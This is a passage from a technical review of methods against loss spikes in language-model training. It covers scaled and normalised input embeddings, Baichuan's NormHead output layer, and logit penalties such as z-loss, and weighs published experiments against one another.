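The gains are more likely to be real at 1.7 billion parameters, where both stable models had lower perplexity than either unstable one on WikiText and LAMBADA. The stable models' perplexity was 6% lower than the baseline's on WikiText and 15% to 18% lower on LAMBADA.

### Was this a fair test of gradient shrinking?

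Gradient shrinking already seemed likely to fail here because it doesn't enlarge the shortcut, which leaves the bound on the gradient unchanged, and because AdamW almost completely cancels a constant factor applied to the gradient. The model with gradient shrinking should therefore have behaved much like a second run of the baseline. The results roughly fit this, since it did better than the baseline at 1.7 billion parameters and worse at 350 million.

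The LAMBADA gaps of 1.3 and 2.2 points are rather large to be due to chance alone, but two runs that spike at different moments may well end further apart than two smooth ones. If the models tied their input and output embeddings, shrinking would also have had a real effect, by changing the balance between the input and output gradients.

The experiment is good evidence that a constant $\alpha$ does not stop spikes in a Pre-LN model trained with Adam. It does not refute the GLM-130B team's report, because their model was about 75 times larger, used a Post-LN variant and had $\beta_2 = 0.95$. They may also have cut $\alpha$ mid-run, which temporarily slows updates to the embedding table, while a constant $\alpha$ does not. A fair test would resume an unstable Post-LN run several times from a checkpoint shortly before a spike, with and without the cut.

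In one experiment, Takase and colleagues compared DeepNet, whose normalisation GLM-130B adopted, with a Pre-LN model that used scaled embeddings. They did not add gradient shrinking to DeepNet. They tested both models on English-to-German translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. At a learning rate of 0.001, DeepNet scored 26.89 and the Pre-LN model 26.67. At 0.003, DeepNet's gradients exploded, while the Pre-LN model scored 26.94. So scaled embeddings may let a Pre-LN model train at a higher learning rate than DeepNet can, with little or no difference in final quality.

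### Higher learning rates and a larger model

Takase and colleagues compared only the baseline and scaled embeddings when they tested a wider range of learning rates and when they tested models with 13 billion parameters. They trained the 13-billion-parameter models on about 105 billion tokens with $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

| Model and peak learning rate | WikiText, baseline | WikiText, scaled | LAMBADA, baseline | LAMBADA, scaled |
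|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, 0.001 | 29.96 | 28.09 | 25.12 | 22.03 |
| 350M, 0.0001 | 34.51 | 35.66 | 32.49 | 37.14 |
| 1.7B, 0.001 | failed | 20.95 | failed | 12.26 |
| 1.7B, 0.0001 | 23.54 | 23.78 | 16.17 | 15.39 |
| 13B, 0.0003 | failed | 14.47 | failed | 5.97 |
| 13B, 0.0001 | 15.12 | 15.25 | 6.50 | 6.53 |

The baseline's loss spiked more often at higher learning rates. At 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0003, its loss began to climb at about step 10,000, and its gradients then became too large for training to continue. Replacing layer normalisation with RMSNorm didn't help. A 350-million-parameter baseline with RMSNorm spiked at about the same points as the original at a learning rate of 0.0005, and exploded at 0.001.

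Lowering the learning rate also prevented the failure at 13 billion parameters, but the resulting model was worse. The baseline at 0.0001 ended with a perplexity 4% higher on WikiText and 9% higher on LAMBADA than the scaled model at 0.0003. Its average accuracy on six standard benchmarks was 56.4%, against 58.1%. With scaled embeddings at the lower rate, accuracy was 56.8%, so about three quarters of the gain came from the higher learning rate, which scaling made usable.

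The two smaller sizes used $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a setting known to make spikes more likely, so some of the baseline's spikes might have disappeared at 0.95. *AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model made up of several expert networks that spiked repeatedly at 0.999, and lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.95 helped. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model whose developers ended its spikes by switching to Pre-LN and lowering $\beta_2$ at the same time.

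The failed run at 13 billion parameters is the most relevant to current practice because it used 0.95. But Takase and colleagues did not train a model of that size with an embedding norm, and their evidence that the norm prevents spikes all comes from runs at 0.999. Even at 0.999, the CLIP image models are a counterexample, though their lack of gradient clipping may explain the difference.

### How large should the embeddings be?

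Scaled embeddings are the simplest of the input-side fixes. Multiplying by $\sqrt d$ takes one operation per entry and adds no parameters. With the usual initialisation, it gives the embeddings a standard deviation of about 0.63, whatever the width of the model. If the input and output tables are separate, developers can multiply the factor into the input table after training, and the finished model needs no extra operation. (The same is true of an embedding norm, because it acts on each row separately.)

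The factor $\sqrt d$ is right only if the embeddings start out small. When Takase and colleagues raised the embeddings' standard deviation to about 5 and about 50, they still saw no spikes, but the loss was worse than at about 1. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) applied the factor to embeddings that were already large enough. In a very small model with a hidden size of 192, it multiplied embeddings with an initial standard deviation of 1 by $\sqrt{192} \approx 13.9$ and by a learned scale. Over 20,000 steps the learned scale fell to about 0.07, which almost exactly cancelled the factor. Removing both multiplications improved the model.

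Scaling the embeddings was also not enough when the sub-layers started out too large. Takase and colleagues trained models with the Xavier initialisation, without the usual reduction of the last matrix in each sub-layer. Scaling the embeddings made spikes less frequent in these models but did not eliminate them. At 1.7 billion parameters, it lowered the WikiText perplexity from 30.10 to 23.16, still well above the 21.29 of the model with small sub-layers. This result is the paper's best support for its claim that stability needs both conditions.

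The absence of spikes may not be the only cause of the gain in quality. AdamW moves each entry of the table by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, so the scaled embedding moves by about $\sqrt d\,\eta$. Scaling therefore acts like larger initial embeddings plus a higher learning rate for the embedding layer. The higher rate can help by itself. *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1.75 trillion tokens with an embedding learning rate $\sqrt d$ (about 45) times the rate for the other weights. It learned faster and reached a lower final loss than a model with a single rate. Scaling is not equivalent to raising the rate alone, because it enlarges the embedding along with the step, so the relative change per step stays the same at first. But the runs by Takase and colleagues cannot show whether the gain came from faster embedding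 updates or a larger shortcut.

### What other groups found

Nishida and colleagues used scaled embeddings, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and gradient clipping at 1.0 in every model they trained. With the standard small initialisation, their 13-billion-parameter model still spiked, even with settings they had chosen for stability, including batches of 4 million tokens and a learning rate that rose gradually over 2,000 steps. The rate peaked at 0.0005, whereas the stable 13-billion-parameter model of Takase and colleagues peaked at 0.0003, so scaling may have raised the highest safe learning rate without removing the limit.

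Nishida and colleagues attribute loss spikes to small initial values, which seems to conflict with the theory behind scaled embeddings, since that theory requires them. In their 13-billion-parameter model, the last matrix of each sub-layer starts at about 0.11 times the size it would otherwise have. Adam moves every weight by a similar amount, so each step changes this matrix about nine times as much in relative terms. In the last feed-forward network, the relative change was larger in the second matrix than in the first before the biggest spike, and the difference narrowed afterwards. To avoid this, they start all matrices at the same size and multiply each by a learned number that sets its effective scale. Training became stable, and WikiText perplexity fell from 12.72 to 12.05. The effective weights could still start out small, so both explanations may be right. Large weights in the sub-layers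 would then amplify gradients, while small ones would be easily disturbed because Adam's updates don't scale with weight size.

Wang and colleagues got results less favourable to scaled embeddings. They trained models based on Llama 2, also on C4 but in BF16, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. They counted a spike whenever the loss was at least ten standard deviations from its average over the previous 1,000 steps. With ordinary gradient clipping, the 7-billion-parameter model had 3 spikes in 9,000 steps. With both clipping and scaled embeddings, it had 8. A 1.3-billion-parameter model with scaled embeddings had 10.

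These counts are too small to show that scaling made training less stable, but the runs do show that scaled embeddings don't reliably prevent spikes. The measure counts steps, so a spike that lasts several steps counts several times, and a smoother loss curve makes it easier for a deviation to cross the threshold. Average zero-shot accuracy at 7 billion parameters was 49.69% without scaling and 49.42% with it. This difference is negligible, since adjusting the settings of the paper's own clipping method moved the same average between 48.88% and 51.04%.

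Meituan's LongCat team tried both scaled embeddings and an embedding norm, and reported that neither had a significant effect on stability (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*). Unlike the other models here, theirs have extra embedding tables for short sequences of tokens and activate only part of their parameters for each token.

Results from OLMo 2 give some independent support to the idea that small embeddings cause instability. The developers knew of the argument by Takase and colleagues, but instead of scaling or normalising the embeddings, they removed weight decay from them so that it would not shrink them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports a spike score of 0.16 with weight decay on the embeddings and 0.092 without it. The score measures how often training values jump far outside their recent range. The developers call the effect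 on stability modest.

These results suggest that small embeddings are one of several causes of spikes. Takase and colleagues chose settings in which this cause mattered a lot, with high learning rates and, in the smaller models, a slow second moment. In the later runs, either the models were already stable or something else made them spike. Takase and colleagues caution that their two conditions may not solve the problem completely, and recommend combining them with other techniques.

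### Does an embedding norm lower quality?

BigScience found that an embedding norm lowered average accuracy by 1.22 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. *SPAM* still warns of this drop, citing BigScience's measurement. Random variation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *Peri-LN* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.4 points on single benchmarks for Pre-LN models trained with five random seeds each. If BigScience's 27 tasks were about as noisy and varied independently, the averages of two models that differed only in random seed would typically be about 0.4 points apart. That figure would be higher if models that did badly on one task tended to do badly on others, so this estimate doesn't rule out chance, but a gap of 1.22 points would be unusual.

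Takase and colleagues think that BigScience's learning rate was too low to show the benefit. If the baseline doesn't spike, a fix for spikes has nothing to improve. Their own results are consistent with this. At the lowest rate, 0.0001, the baseline had better perplexity than the models with scaled embeddings in five of six comparisons. At all higher rates, the scaled models did better.

This doesn't fully explain BigScience's result. BigScience used a peak learning rate of 0.0002, and Takase and colleagues tested nothing between 0.0001 and 0.0005 at a similar model size. An absence of spikes would also explain why a model with the fix might perform the same as one without it, but not why it would perform worse. It may have performed worse because enlarging the embeddings makes the blocks' initial contribution to the shortcut relatively small, and the blocks need longer to catch up at a low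 learning rate. That would fit the poor results of the 350-million-parameter model at 0.0001. But such a delay should matter less in a long run, and BigScience trained on 300 billion tokens, about eight times as many as Takase and colleagues used for their smaller models.

Takase and colleagues also left out the embedding norm when they varied the learning rate. The norm and scaling are not interchangeable, because layer normalisation removes most of the differences in length between embeddings, while scaling preserves them. These differences affect how much weight a token's embedding has on the shortcut compared with what the blocks add. In the four-way comparison, the norm did as well as scaling on WikiText but slightly worse on LAMBADA at both model sizes. The slightly worse results could be due to losing the length differences, or to chance.

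The two studies also used different data and measures. BigScience trained on the Pile and measured task accuracy, while Takase and colleagues trained on C4 and mostly measured perplexity. Perplexity and task accuracy can rank methods differently when the effects are small. At 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0001, scaled embeddings had slightly worse perplexity than the baseline but slightly higher average accuracy.

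In the LongCat experiments, which were as long as BigScience's, the effect on quality was positive. After 300 billion tokens, Liu and colleagues found that the output of the first attention layer had about ten times the norm of the embedding it was added to, so it drowned out the embedding. Scaling or normalising the embeddings corrected this and lowered the training loss and both validation losses by 0.02, or about 2% in perplexity. They report this figure for the two methods together. Their models also had extra embedding tables, and so more information to lose when attention drowned out the embeddings, so an ordinary model might gain less.

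Dettmers and colleagues had also measured a small improvement with the norm, in a much smaller model. The penalty BigScience measured may have been real for its settings, but it comes from one pair of runs, and the other comparisons mostly found a gain or no clear difference. At learning rates high enough to make an unmodified model spike, the norm probably improves quality on balance.

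## What does normalising the output embeddings do?

The Chinese company Baichuan trained the two Baichuan 2 language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, in BF16 on 2.6 trillion tokens. Their output layer, NormHead, divides each row of the output embedding by its length before computing logits, so the row's length doesn't affect the token's logit. In a short test by Baichuan, this removed severe instability at the start of training. A later test by another company found better benchmark scores with NormHead. Both results come from very few runs, and Ant Group, which adopted NormHead in early 2025, seems to have dropped it by the end of that year.

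### Scoring by angle

If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the row $e_i$ and the final hidden state $h$, NormHead changes the logit as follows:

$$l_i = e_i\cdot h = \lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_i \quad\longrightarrow\quad l_i = \frac{e_i}{\lVert e_i\rVert}\cdot h = \lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

Suppose $h$ has length 5 and there are two candidate tokens:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
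| Length of the row | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Cosine of the angle to $h$ | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Logit with an ordinary head | 8.0 | 2.25 |
| Logit with NormHead | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Token B's row is closer in direction to $h$, but an ordinary head gives B the lower logit because its row is short. If these were the only two tokens, A would get a probability of 99.7% with an ordinary head, while B would get 62% with NormHead. A team therefore can't add NormHead to a finished model without retraining it.

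No logit can now be larger than the length of $h$. In Baichuan 2, $h$ is the output of an RMSNorm, so its length is $\sqrt d$ while the learned gains are at 1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, which has a hidden size of 4,096, that is 64. This limit still allows confident predictions. If the logits of the other 125,695 tokens in the vocabulary have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, a token needs a logit of about 17 to reach a probability of 99%, which corresponds to a cosine of only 0.26 between $h$ and the token's output embedding.

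However, the limit on the logits doubles if the gains of the last RMSNorm double during training. NormHead also doesn't stop all rows from acquiring a common direction, which would shift all logits together. With the gains at 1, this shift cannot exceed 64, but BF16 numbers just below 64 are 0.25 apart, so some rounding error is still possible. Baichuan evidently didn't think NormHead was enough to control the logits, because it also added a penalty on the largest one.

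### What happens to the length of a row

The model still stores each row at its full length and normalises a copy. To find the gradient for the stored row, start with the gradient for the normalised row, which is $(p_i-y_i)\,h$, as in an ordinary head. Backpropagation then multiplies it by the derivative of the normalisation. With $\hat e_i$ for the normalised row, this gives

$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L = \frac{1}{\lVert e_i\rVert}\left(I-\hat e_i\hat e_i^\top\right)(p_i-y_i)\,h = \frac{p_i-y_i}{\lVert e_i\rVert}\Big(h-(\hat e_i\cdot h)\,\hat e_i\Big)$$

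The bracket on the right is $h$ without its component along the row. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the row and can only turn it. Its length is $|p_i-y_i|\,\lVert h\rVert\sin\theta_i/\lVert e_i\rVert$. In the example, the gradient's length is 1.5 times the prediction error for token A and 4.4 times for token B. With an ordinary head, it would be 5 times the error for both.

Normalisation stops a row's stored length from affecting the logit, but the length still affects how fast the row's direction changes. Although AdamW largely cancels the factor $1/\lVert e_i\rVert$ in the gradient, a step of the same size turns a shorter row through a larger angle. At Baichuan 2's peak learning rate of 0.0002, AdamW can move a row of 4,096 entries by about $0.0002 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.0128$ per step. This turns a row of length 1 by about 0.7 degrees and a row of length 0.1 by about 7 degrees.

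Weight decay takes on a different role too. In an ordinary head it pulls the logits towards zero. With NormHead it has no direct effect on them, but it shortens the stored rows and so makes them turn faster. Perpendicular steps lengthen the rows again, as they do with BLOOM's embedding norm. If successive steps $\Delta$ are perpendicular to the row and otherwise unrelated, the squared length grows by $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ per step and shrinks by a fraction $2\eta\lambda$. The two balance when

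$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\lVert e_i\rVert} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

With Baichuan 2's weight decay of 0.1, this is 0.0063 radians, or about 0.36 degrees, per step. The result doesn't depend on the size of the updates. A rare token with tiny updates ends up with a shorter row than a common token, but in the long run both rows turn at the same rate. The calculation is idealised, since AdamW's steps are not exactly perpendicular to the row. Rows also take about $1/(2\eta\lambda) = 25{,}000$ steps at the peak learning rate to approach the balance, so the calculation is a poor guide to the start of training.

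A rare token's row could still cause problems before or after that point. Once the row has shrunk to match its usual tiny updates, a single unusually large update changes its direction a lot. NormHead would then have replaced a row that hardly affects the predictions with one whose direction occasionally changes sharply.

### Baichuan's two reasons

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Baichuan 2*, give two reasons for NormHead, one of which is stability. In preliminary experiments, the lengths of the output rows tended to be unstable, and the rows of rare tokens shrank, which disturbed the training dynamics.

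A shrunken row could hurt predictions. With an ordinary head and a hidden state of length 64, a row of length 0.1 can't produce a logit above 6.4 at any angle. Under the same assumptions as before, the model could never predict that token with confidence, even where no other token fits. It is less clear why this should make the loss jump, because rare tokens make up little of the loss and a short row passes little gradient back to $h$.

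The cause of the shrinking is also uncertain. Weight decay is an obvious candidate, because it shortens all rows by the same fraction and a rare token provides few strong gradients to lengthen its row again. AdamW complicates this explanation, since it enlarges small gradients as long as they stay well above $\epsilon$. Yang and colleagues give no measurements of the shrinking, but it is plausible because *TIDE* found it too.

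Two later teams report related problems at the output. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that in preliminary experiments for the Ling models, the head's output norm often became unstable, particularly during loss spikes. If "output norm" means the size of the logits, this instability would be expected in any spike, whatever its cause. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, which describes a family of small models from the video platform Bilibili, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the head's gradient is ten times larger than that of any other layer and that rare tokens cause oscillation there. A large gradient is not in itself a problem under AdamW, but the oscillation could be. They also describe GLM-130B's gradient shrink as acting on the output layer, whereas Zeng and colleagues applied it to the input embedding.

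Baichuan's other reason is that an embedding's meaning lies in its direction, not its length. Yang and colleagues found that a word's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity had related meanings, while those by Euclidean distance were "meaningless in some way". Since the dot product depends on both length and angle, they concluded that scoring by angle alone would remove the interference from length. They don't show lists of neighbours or retrieval scores, or specify whether the vectors came from the input or the output table.

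Even if the observation is right, it is weak support for NormHead. Unequal lengths alone can spoil a search by Euclidean distance. Suppose a word's vector has length 2. A related word of length 2 at a cosine of 0.4 is 2.19 away, while an unrelated word of length 0.3 at a right angle is only 2.02 away. Short vectors therefore turn up as neighbours of almost everything. But the head never uses Euclidean distance. It compares a token with a context, and the length of the token's row could carry useful information other than meaning, such as how common the token is or how strongly its score should respond to the context.

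### The test at 7 billion parameters

To test NormHead, Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 12,000 steps with and without it. They kept everything else the same, including the random seed, data order, batch size and learning rate. Training without NormHead was very unstable at the beginning, while training with it was stable and had a lower loss.

This comparison is cleaner than any that BigScience or the GLM-130B team published for their fixes at full scale, because only one thing changed and the model was one that Baichuan released. It is still a single pair of loss curves, without benchmark scores or a repeat with another seed. The two runs shared a seed, which removes one source of variation but doesn't show how often training with an ordinary head would become unstable.

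The result also seems to depend on something particular to Baichuan's setup. Its training settings were already cautious, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002 reached over 2,000 steps, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and gradient clipping at 0.5, half the usual limit. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 2-style model of the same size with an ordinary head, a higher learning rate and looser clipping, yet it had only three spikes. One difference is that Baichuan 2 has a vocabulary of 125,696 tokens, compared with Llama 2's 32,000, so many more of Baichuan 2's tokens are rare. That would fit Baichuan's explanation, but nobody varied the vocabulary in the test.

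Another possibility is the initial scale of the logits. With NormHead, random rows give initial logits a standard deviation of about 1 whatever the initial size of the weights, whereas with an ordinary head it depends on that size. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, the logits start with one of 1.28, which is hardly different, but much larger initial weights could make the first steps unstable. A third run, with an ordinary head whose rows start at length 1 but are not kept there, would have separated the two effects.

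Because the instability came early, the test provides little evidence about spikes later in training. The full 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models completed training on 2.6 trillion tokens, but they also used the penalty on large logits, so their success can't be attributed to NormHead alone.

### A longer test at 1 billion parameters

Li and colleagues ran a much longer comparison. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether they used NormHead, each on a trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. Throughout training, the model with NormHead had a higher average score on six benchmarks: MMLU, two Chinese counterparts, two sets of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. Li and colleagues show the scores only as curves, and again did only one run of each kind at this size, though a 100-million-parameter model showed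 the same overall behaviour.

A lead that persists over a trillion tokens is better evidence of a quality gain than a lower loss after 12,000 steps. But it is not evidence that NormHead prevents spikes, because Li and colleagues report no spikes or divergence in the model with the ordinary head. The two tests therefore support different benefits, and neither replicates the other's main finding.

In this experiment, the total gradient norm was higher with NormHead than with the ordinary head. It rose quickly at the start, then more slowly. The formula for the gradient may explain this. Rows shorter than 1 receive a larger gradient than they would in an ordinary head. As perpendicular steps lengthen the rows, the gradient for a given error falls, which would slow the later rise. Checking this would require the lengths of the rows, which Li and colleagues don't give.

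Takase and colleagues attribute the benefit of scaled input embeddings to smaller gradients, but NormHead did not work by making gradients smaller. A higher total gradient norm also makes clipping more likely, and Li and colleagues clipped at 1.0 in their main run.

They say that NormHead allows higher learning rates. They trained their main model, Index-1.9B, on 2.8 trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0005, after a warm-up of only 100 steps, but they didn't try an ordinary head with the same settings. In a separate experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model did better at 0.0005 than at 0.0002. This shows that a higher rate is useful but doesn't show that NormHead makes it possible.

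### Cost in training and use

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the output embedding has 125,696 rows of 4,096 entries, or 515 million numbers. Normalising it takes about three operations per number, or 1.5 billion. Multiplying the table with the hidden states of a single 4,096-token sequence takes about 4.2 trillion operations, so normalisation adds well under 0.1% to the output layer's arithmetic in training. It has a larger effect on memory use. The normalised copy occupies about 1 GB in BF16, and a straightforward implementation keeps it until the backward pass. Splitting the table across a machine's eight GPUs would reduce this to about 130 MB per GPU.

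When the finished model generates text one token at a time, the head performs only about a billion operations per token, and normalising the table each time would more than double its work. Baichuan's code therefore normalises the table once, at the first use outside training, and overwrites the stored rows with the result. After that, the head does the same amount of work as an ordinary one. If the input and output embeddings were tied, overwriting the rows would also change the input embeddings, so the program would need a separate copy.

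This shortcut caused problems for people who fine-tuned the model. The original code replaced the table with a new parameter object. In *Update modeling_baichuan.py*, JaheimLee proposed a one-line change that writes the normalised values into the existing object instead. kuaizhirui ran into the problem while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model with DeepSpeed, a library that can split each parameter over many GPUs. DeepSpeed keeps track of the parameters it has split, so replacing one with a new object could plausibly break it. In *fix NormHead eval*, kuaizhirui copied Baichuan's own correction from the 13-billion-parameter chat model.

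The one-line change doesn't fix a second problem. The code sets a flag once it has normalised the table, and the training branch in that version doesn't reset it. If a user evaluates the model, trains it further and evaluates it again in the same program, the second evaluation uses the stored rows without normalising them again, even though training has moved their lengths away from 1. With the small steps of fine-tuning, the error would usually be slight and therefore hard to notice.

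### Can a model do without the lengths?

With NormHead, the model can no longer use the length of a row to make some tokens' scores respond more strongly to the context than others', or to help encode how common a token is. It can still encode frequency with angles. Suppose the hidden state has length 64 and its component along one fixed direction is always 32. A token a million times rarer than another needs a logit lower by $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$. The model can produce this gap by giving the common token's row a cosine of +0.22 with the fixed direction and the rare token's row a cosine of −0.22. This leaves 98% of each row's length for everything else, so fixing the row lengths need not hurt the model much, at least in encoding frequency.

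The normalised Transformer, or nGPT, multiplies each token's logit by its own learned scale. It needs these scales because its hidden states and the vectors that make up its weight matrices all have length 1. Every logit would otherwise lie between −1 and 1, and in a vocabulary the size of Baichuan 2's no token could get a probability above 0.006%. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) point out in *Training nGPT* that the row lengths of an ordinary head act as the same per-token scales. NormHead removes these separate scales but lets the length of $h$ set a common one.

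In an 8-billion-parameter nGPT model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the scales of different tokens grew at different rates. The model evidently used the ability to scale tokens separately, which NormHead removes, though this doesn't show that it would have done worse without it. The average scale grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, which matters for stability because the scale also multiplies the gradient passing from the output to all earlier layers. Loshchilov and Ginsburg suggest that the same effect may contribute to the growth of gradient norms in long runs of ordinary models. They propose dividing the scales by their average in the backward pass only, which caused no visible loss of performance in preliminary experiments.

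NormHead stops the rows of the output embedding matrix from growing, but the gains of the final RMSNorm can grow instead. These gains multiply the hidden state in the forward pass and the gradient in the backward pass, so if training increases them to make predictions sharper, the gradient reaching the rest of the model also grows.

nGPT also avoids the drifting lengths of the stored rows. It normalises the parameters that the optimizer itself works on, so a row always starts the next step at length 1, and it applies no weight decay to these vectors. Loshchilov and Ginsburg warn that a common mistake is to normalise only the model's working copy and leave the optimizer's copy free. NormHead does something similar on purpose.

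A 30-billion-parameter model trained with Loshchilov and Ginsburg's recipe needed about half as many tokens to reach the same loss as an unnormalised model trained with AdamW. The recipe changes the normalisation of the whole network, the optimizer and the learning rate schedule. They did not test these changes separately, so the result doesn't show how much normalising the output embeddings contributed.

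Other researchers normalise the updates to the output rows rather than the rows themselves. *MuonIO* (2026) lists several optimizers of this kind. In their simplest form, every row moves the same distance per step, whether its token is rare or common, but rows can still end up with different lengths. *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) compares such a rule with AdamW in 18 runs, using three seeds for each model size. That is a much better design than a single pair of runs, although the rule also uses its own learning rate and no weight decay on the head.

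### Ant Group's models with and without NormHead

The largest models known to have used NormHead are Ant Group's Ling-Lite and Ling-Plus of March 2025, with 16.8 and 290 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, so Ling-Plus uses only 28.8 billion parameters per token. The Ling team found such models less stable than ordinary ones and reported that NormHead significantly improved stability in their experiments.

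*Every FLOP Counts* is more specific than Baichuan about the kind of failure. It lists NormHead among its measures against loss divergence, which it attributes to numerical problems in the softmax. When the loss spiked, the team skipped the update, saved the data to retry later, and lowered the learning rate for that step if the spike came back. The final training run had no divergence and no wide spikes, but it can't show how much NormHead contributed because all these measures were active, along with others to keep the experts evenly loaded.

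Ant Group's next generation of models, Ling 2.0, apparently doesn't use NormHead. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on these models of up to a trillion parameters, doesn't list it in its description of the basic architecture. The report does list QKNorm, which normalises the queries and keys inside attention, and says it significantly improved stability in low-precision training. The configuration file in *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*, an upload of a trillion-parameter model with the same dimensions, has NormHead switched off and QKNorm switched on.

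The setting and the description of the architecture together suggest that the team dropped NormHead. The setting alone doesn't prove that they trained without it, because they could have normalised the table once before release and then switched the operation off. They give no reason for the change. Ling 2.0 also differs from its predecessor in its number format, its data and how it balances its experts, so the change shows only that a team with experience of NormHead no longer considered it necessary, not that it had failed.

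## How does normalising the output embeddings compare with other limits on the logits?

No published experiment compares NormHead with other limits on the logits, so this comparison rests partly on reasoning. The main alternatives are z-loss, which penalises large logits; soft-capping, which squeezes them into a fixed range; and centring, which subtracts the average output embedding from each output embedding. All three reduce slow divergence in small models and reach a similar best loss. They mainly counter a shift shared by all logits. NormHead limits this shift only loosely, but it fixes the length of each output embedding, which the others do not.

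### Why the logits can drift

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because a number $a$ added to all of them cancels:

$$\frac{e^{l_i+a}}{\sum_j e^{l_j+a}} = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The loss therefore gives the model no reason to undo such a shift. The size of the shift depends on the average output row $\mu$, because the average logit is

$$\bar l = \mu\cdot h, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} e_i$$

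The gradient that passes back to the hidden state $h$ doesn't depend on $\mu$ either. The prediction errors $p_i - y_i$ add up to zero, so subtracting $\mu$ from every row changes nothing:

$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,e_i = \sum_i (p_i-y_i)(e_i-\mu)$$

AdamW moves $\mu$ because it scales the rows' gradients unevenly. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and the correct token's row receives the gradient $-0.9h$ while the other nine receive $+0.1h$ each, so the gradients sum to zero. If AdamW scaled all ten to the same size, one row would move towards $h$ and nine would move away from it, so $\mu$ would move away by 0.8 of a step. In a real vocabulary, nearly all tokens are wrong at any position, so the imbalance can be larger. If the hidden states have some direction in common, these moves accumulate and the average logit falls. This would explain why the logits in the small models of Wortsman and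 colleagues became very negative rather than very positive.

### How drift becomes divergence

Chen and colleagues say this drift does damage only through rounding. BF16 numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%, but if both shift by −1,025, BF16 rounds them both to −1,024 and the probabilities become 50% each. Careful softmax code subtracts the largest logit first, but the rounding has already erased the difference. The damage therefore depends on how large the average logit is compared with the spread of the logits around it.

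They tested this by changing the precision of the output layer alone. Their models had 28 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount considered optimal for that size, without weight decay. The table shows how many of five runs diverged late in training at each peak learning rate (a dash means that they report no result):

| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
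|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| BF16 arithmetic, FP32 weights | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| BF16 arithmetic and weights | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but the loss stayed stable. Since only the precision of one layer differed, this is strong evidence that rounding causes the loss to diverge as the logits grow.

Standard software can round the gradient of the correct token's logit to zero when the model is very confident, so the errors no longer add up to zero. Chen and colleagues also tried a loss calculation that corrects this. With BF16 arithmetic and FP32 weights, none of the five corrected runs failed at a learning rate of 0.1, although their logits and the rounding errors in them kept growing. Errors in the logits were evidently not enough to make those runs fail within 16 billion tokens, so errors in the gradient probably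 contribute as well. With BF16 weights, all five corrected runs still failed, but later.

Computing the output layer in FP32 is the most direct fix, but it doubles the memory needed for the logits and makes matrix multiplication much slower on current chips. With Baichuan 2's vocabulary, the logits of one 4,096-token sequence take up about 1 GB in BF16 and 2 GB in FP32. The other fixes keep the lower-precision arithmetic and limit the logits' values.

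### Penalties on large logits

PaLM's developers introduced z-loss, an extra term in the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_z = \lambda\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{l_j}, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

A shift of all logits by $a$ changes $\log Z$ by exactly $a$, so the penalty now discourages drift. Its gradient for logit $i$ is $2\lambda \log Z\, p_i$. If $\log Z$ is 100, these gradients add up to 0.02 over the vocabulary. That is small next to the error on a badly predicted token, but it opposes the shift at every position, and the ordinary loss does not oppose it at all.

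The push from z-loss on each logit is proportional to $p_i$, so it has little effect on the logits of unlikely tokens. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that a single logit can become arbitrarily negative without a penalty. Z-loss also doesn't hold the average logit at zero. The penalty is zero when $Z = 1$, and if all 50,304 logits of a typical vocabulary are equal, each must be −10.8 to meet that condition.

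Unlike a shift of the logits, z-loss changes the gradient that the rest of the network receives. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) traces this gradient and shows that the value of the penalty doesn't determine its effect on the weights. If the embeddings are tied, for example, the penalty changes the shared table both directly at the output and through the whole network at the input. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* also reports that two implementations of z-loss gave the same penalty but behaved differently in the backward pass. The difference affected neither the loss nor the benchmark scores in the developers' experiments, but they retrained from the point where the runs had diverged as a precaution.

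Baichuan 2's max-z loss penalises only the largest logit:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{max-z}} = 2\times10^{-4}\,\left(\max_i l_i\right)^2$$

Penalising the largest logit is similar to z-loss, which penalises $\log Z$, because $\log Z$ always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus $\log V$. For Baichuan 2's vocabulary, $\log V$ is 11.7, so the two penalties restrain almost the same quantity once the logits have drifted far from zero.

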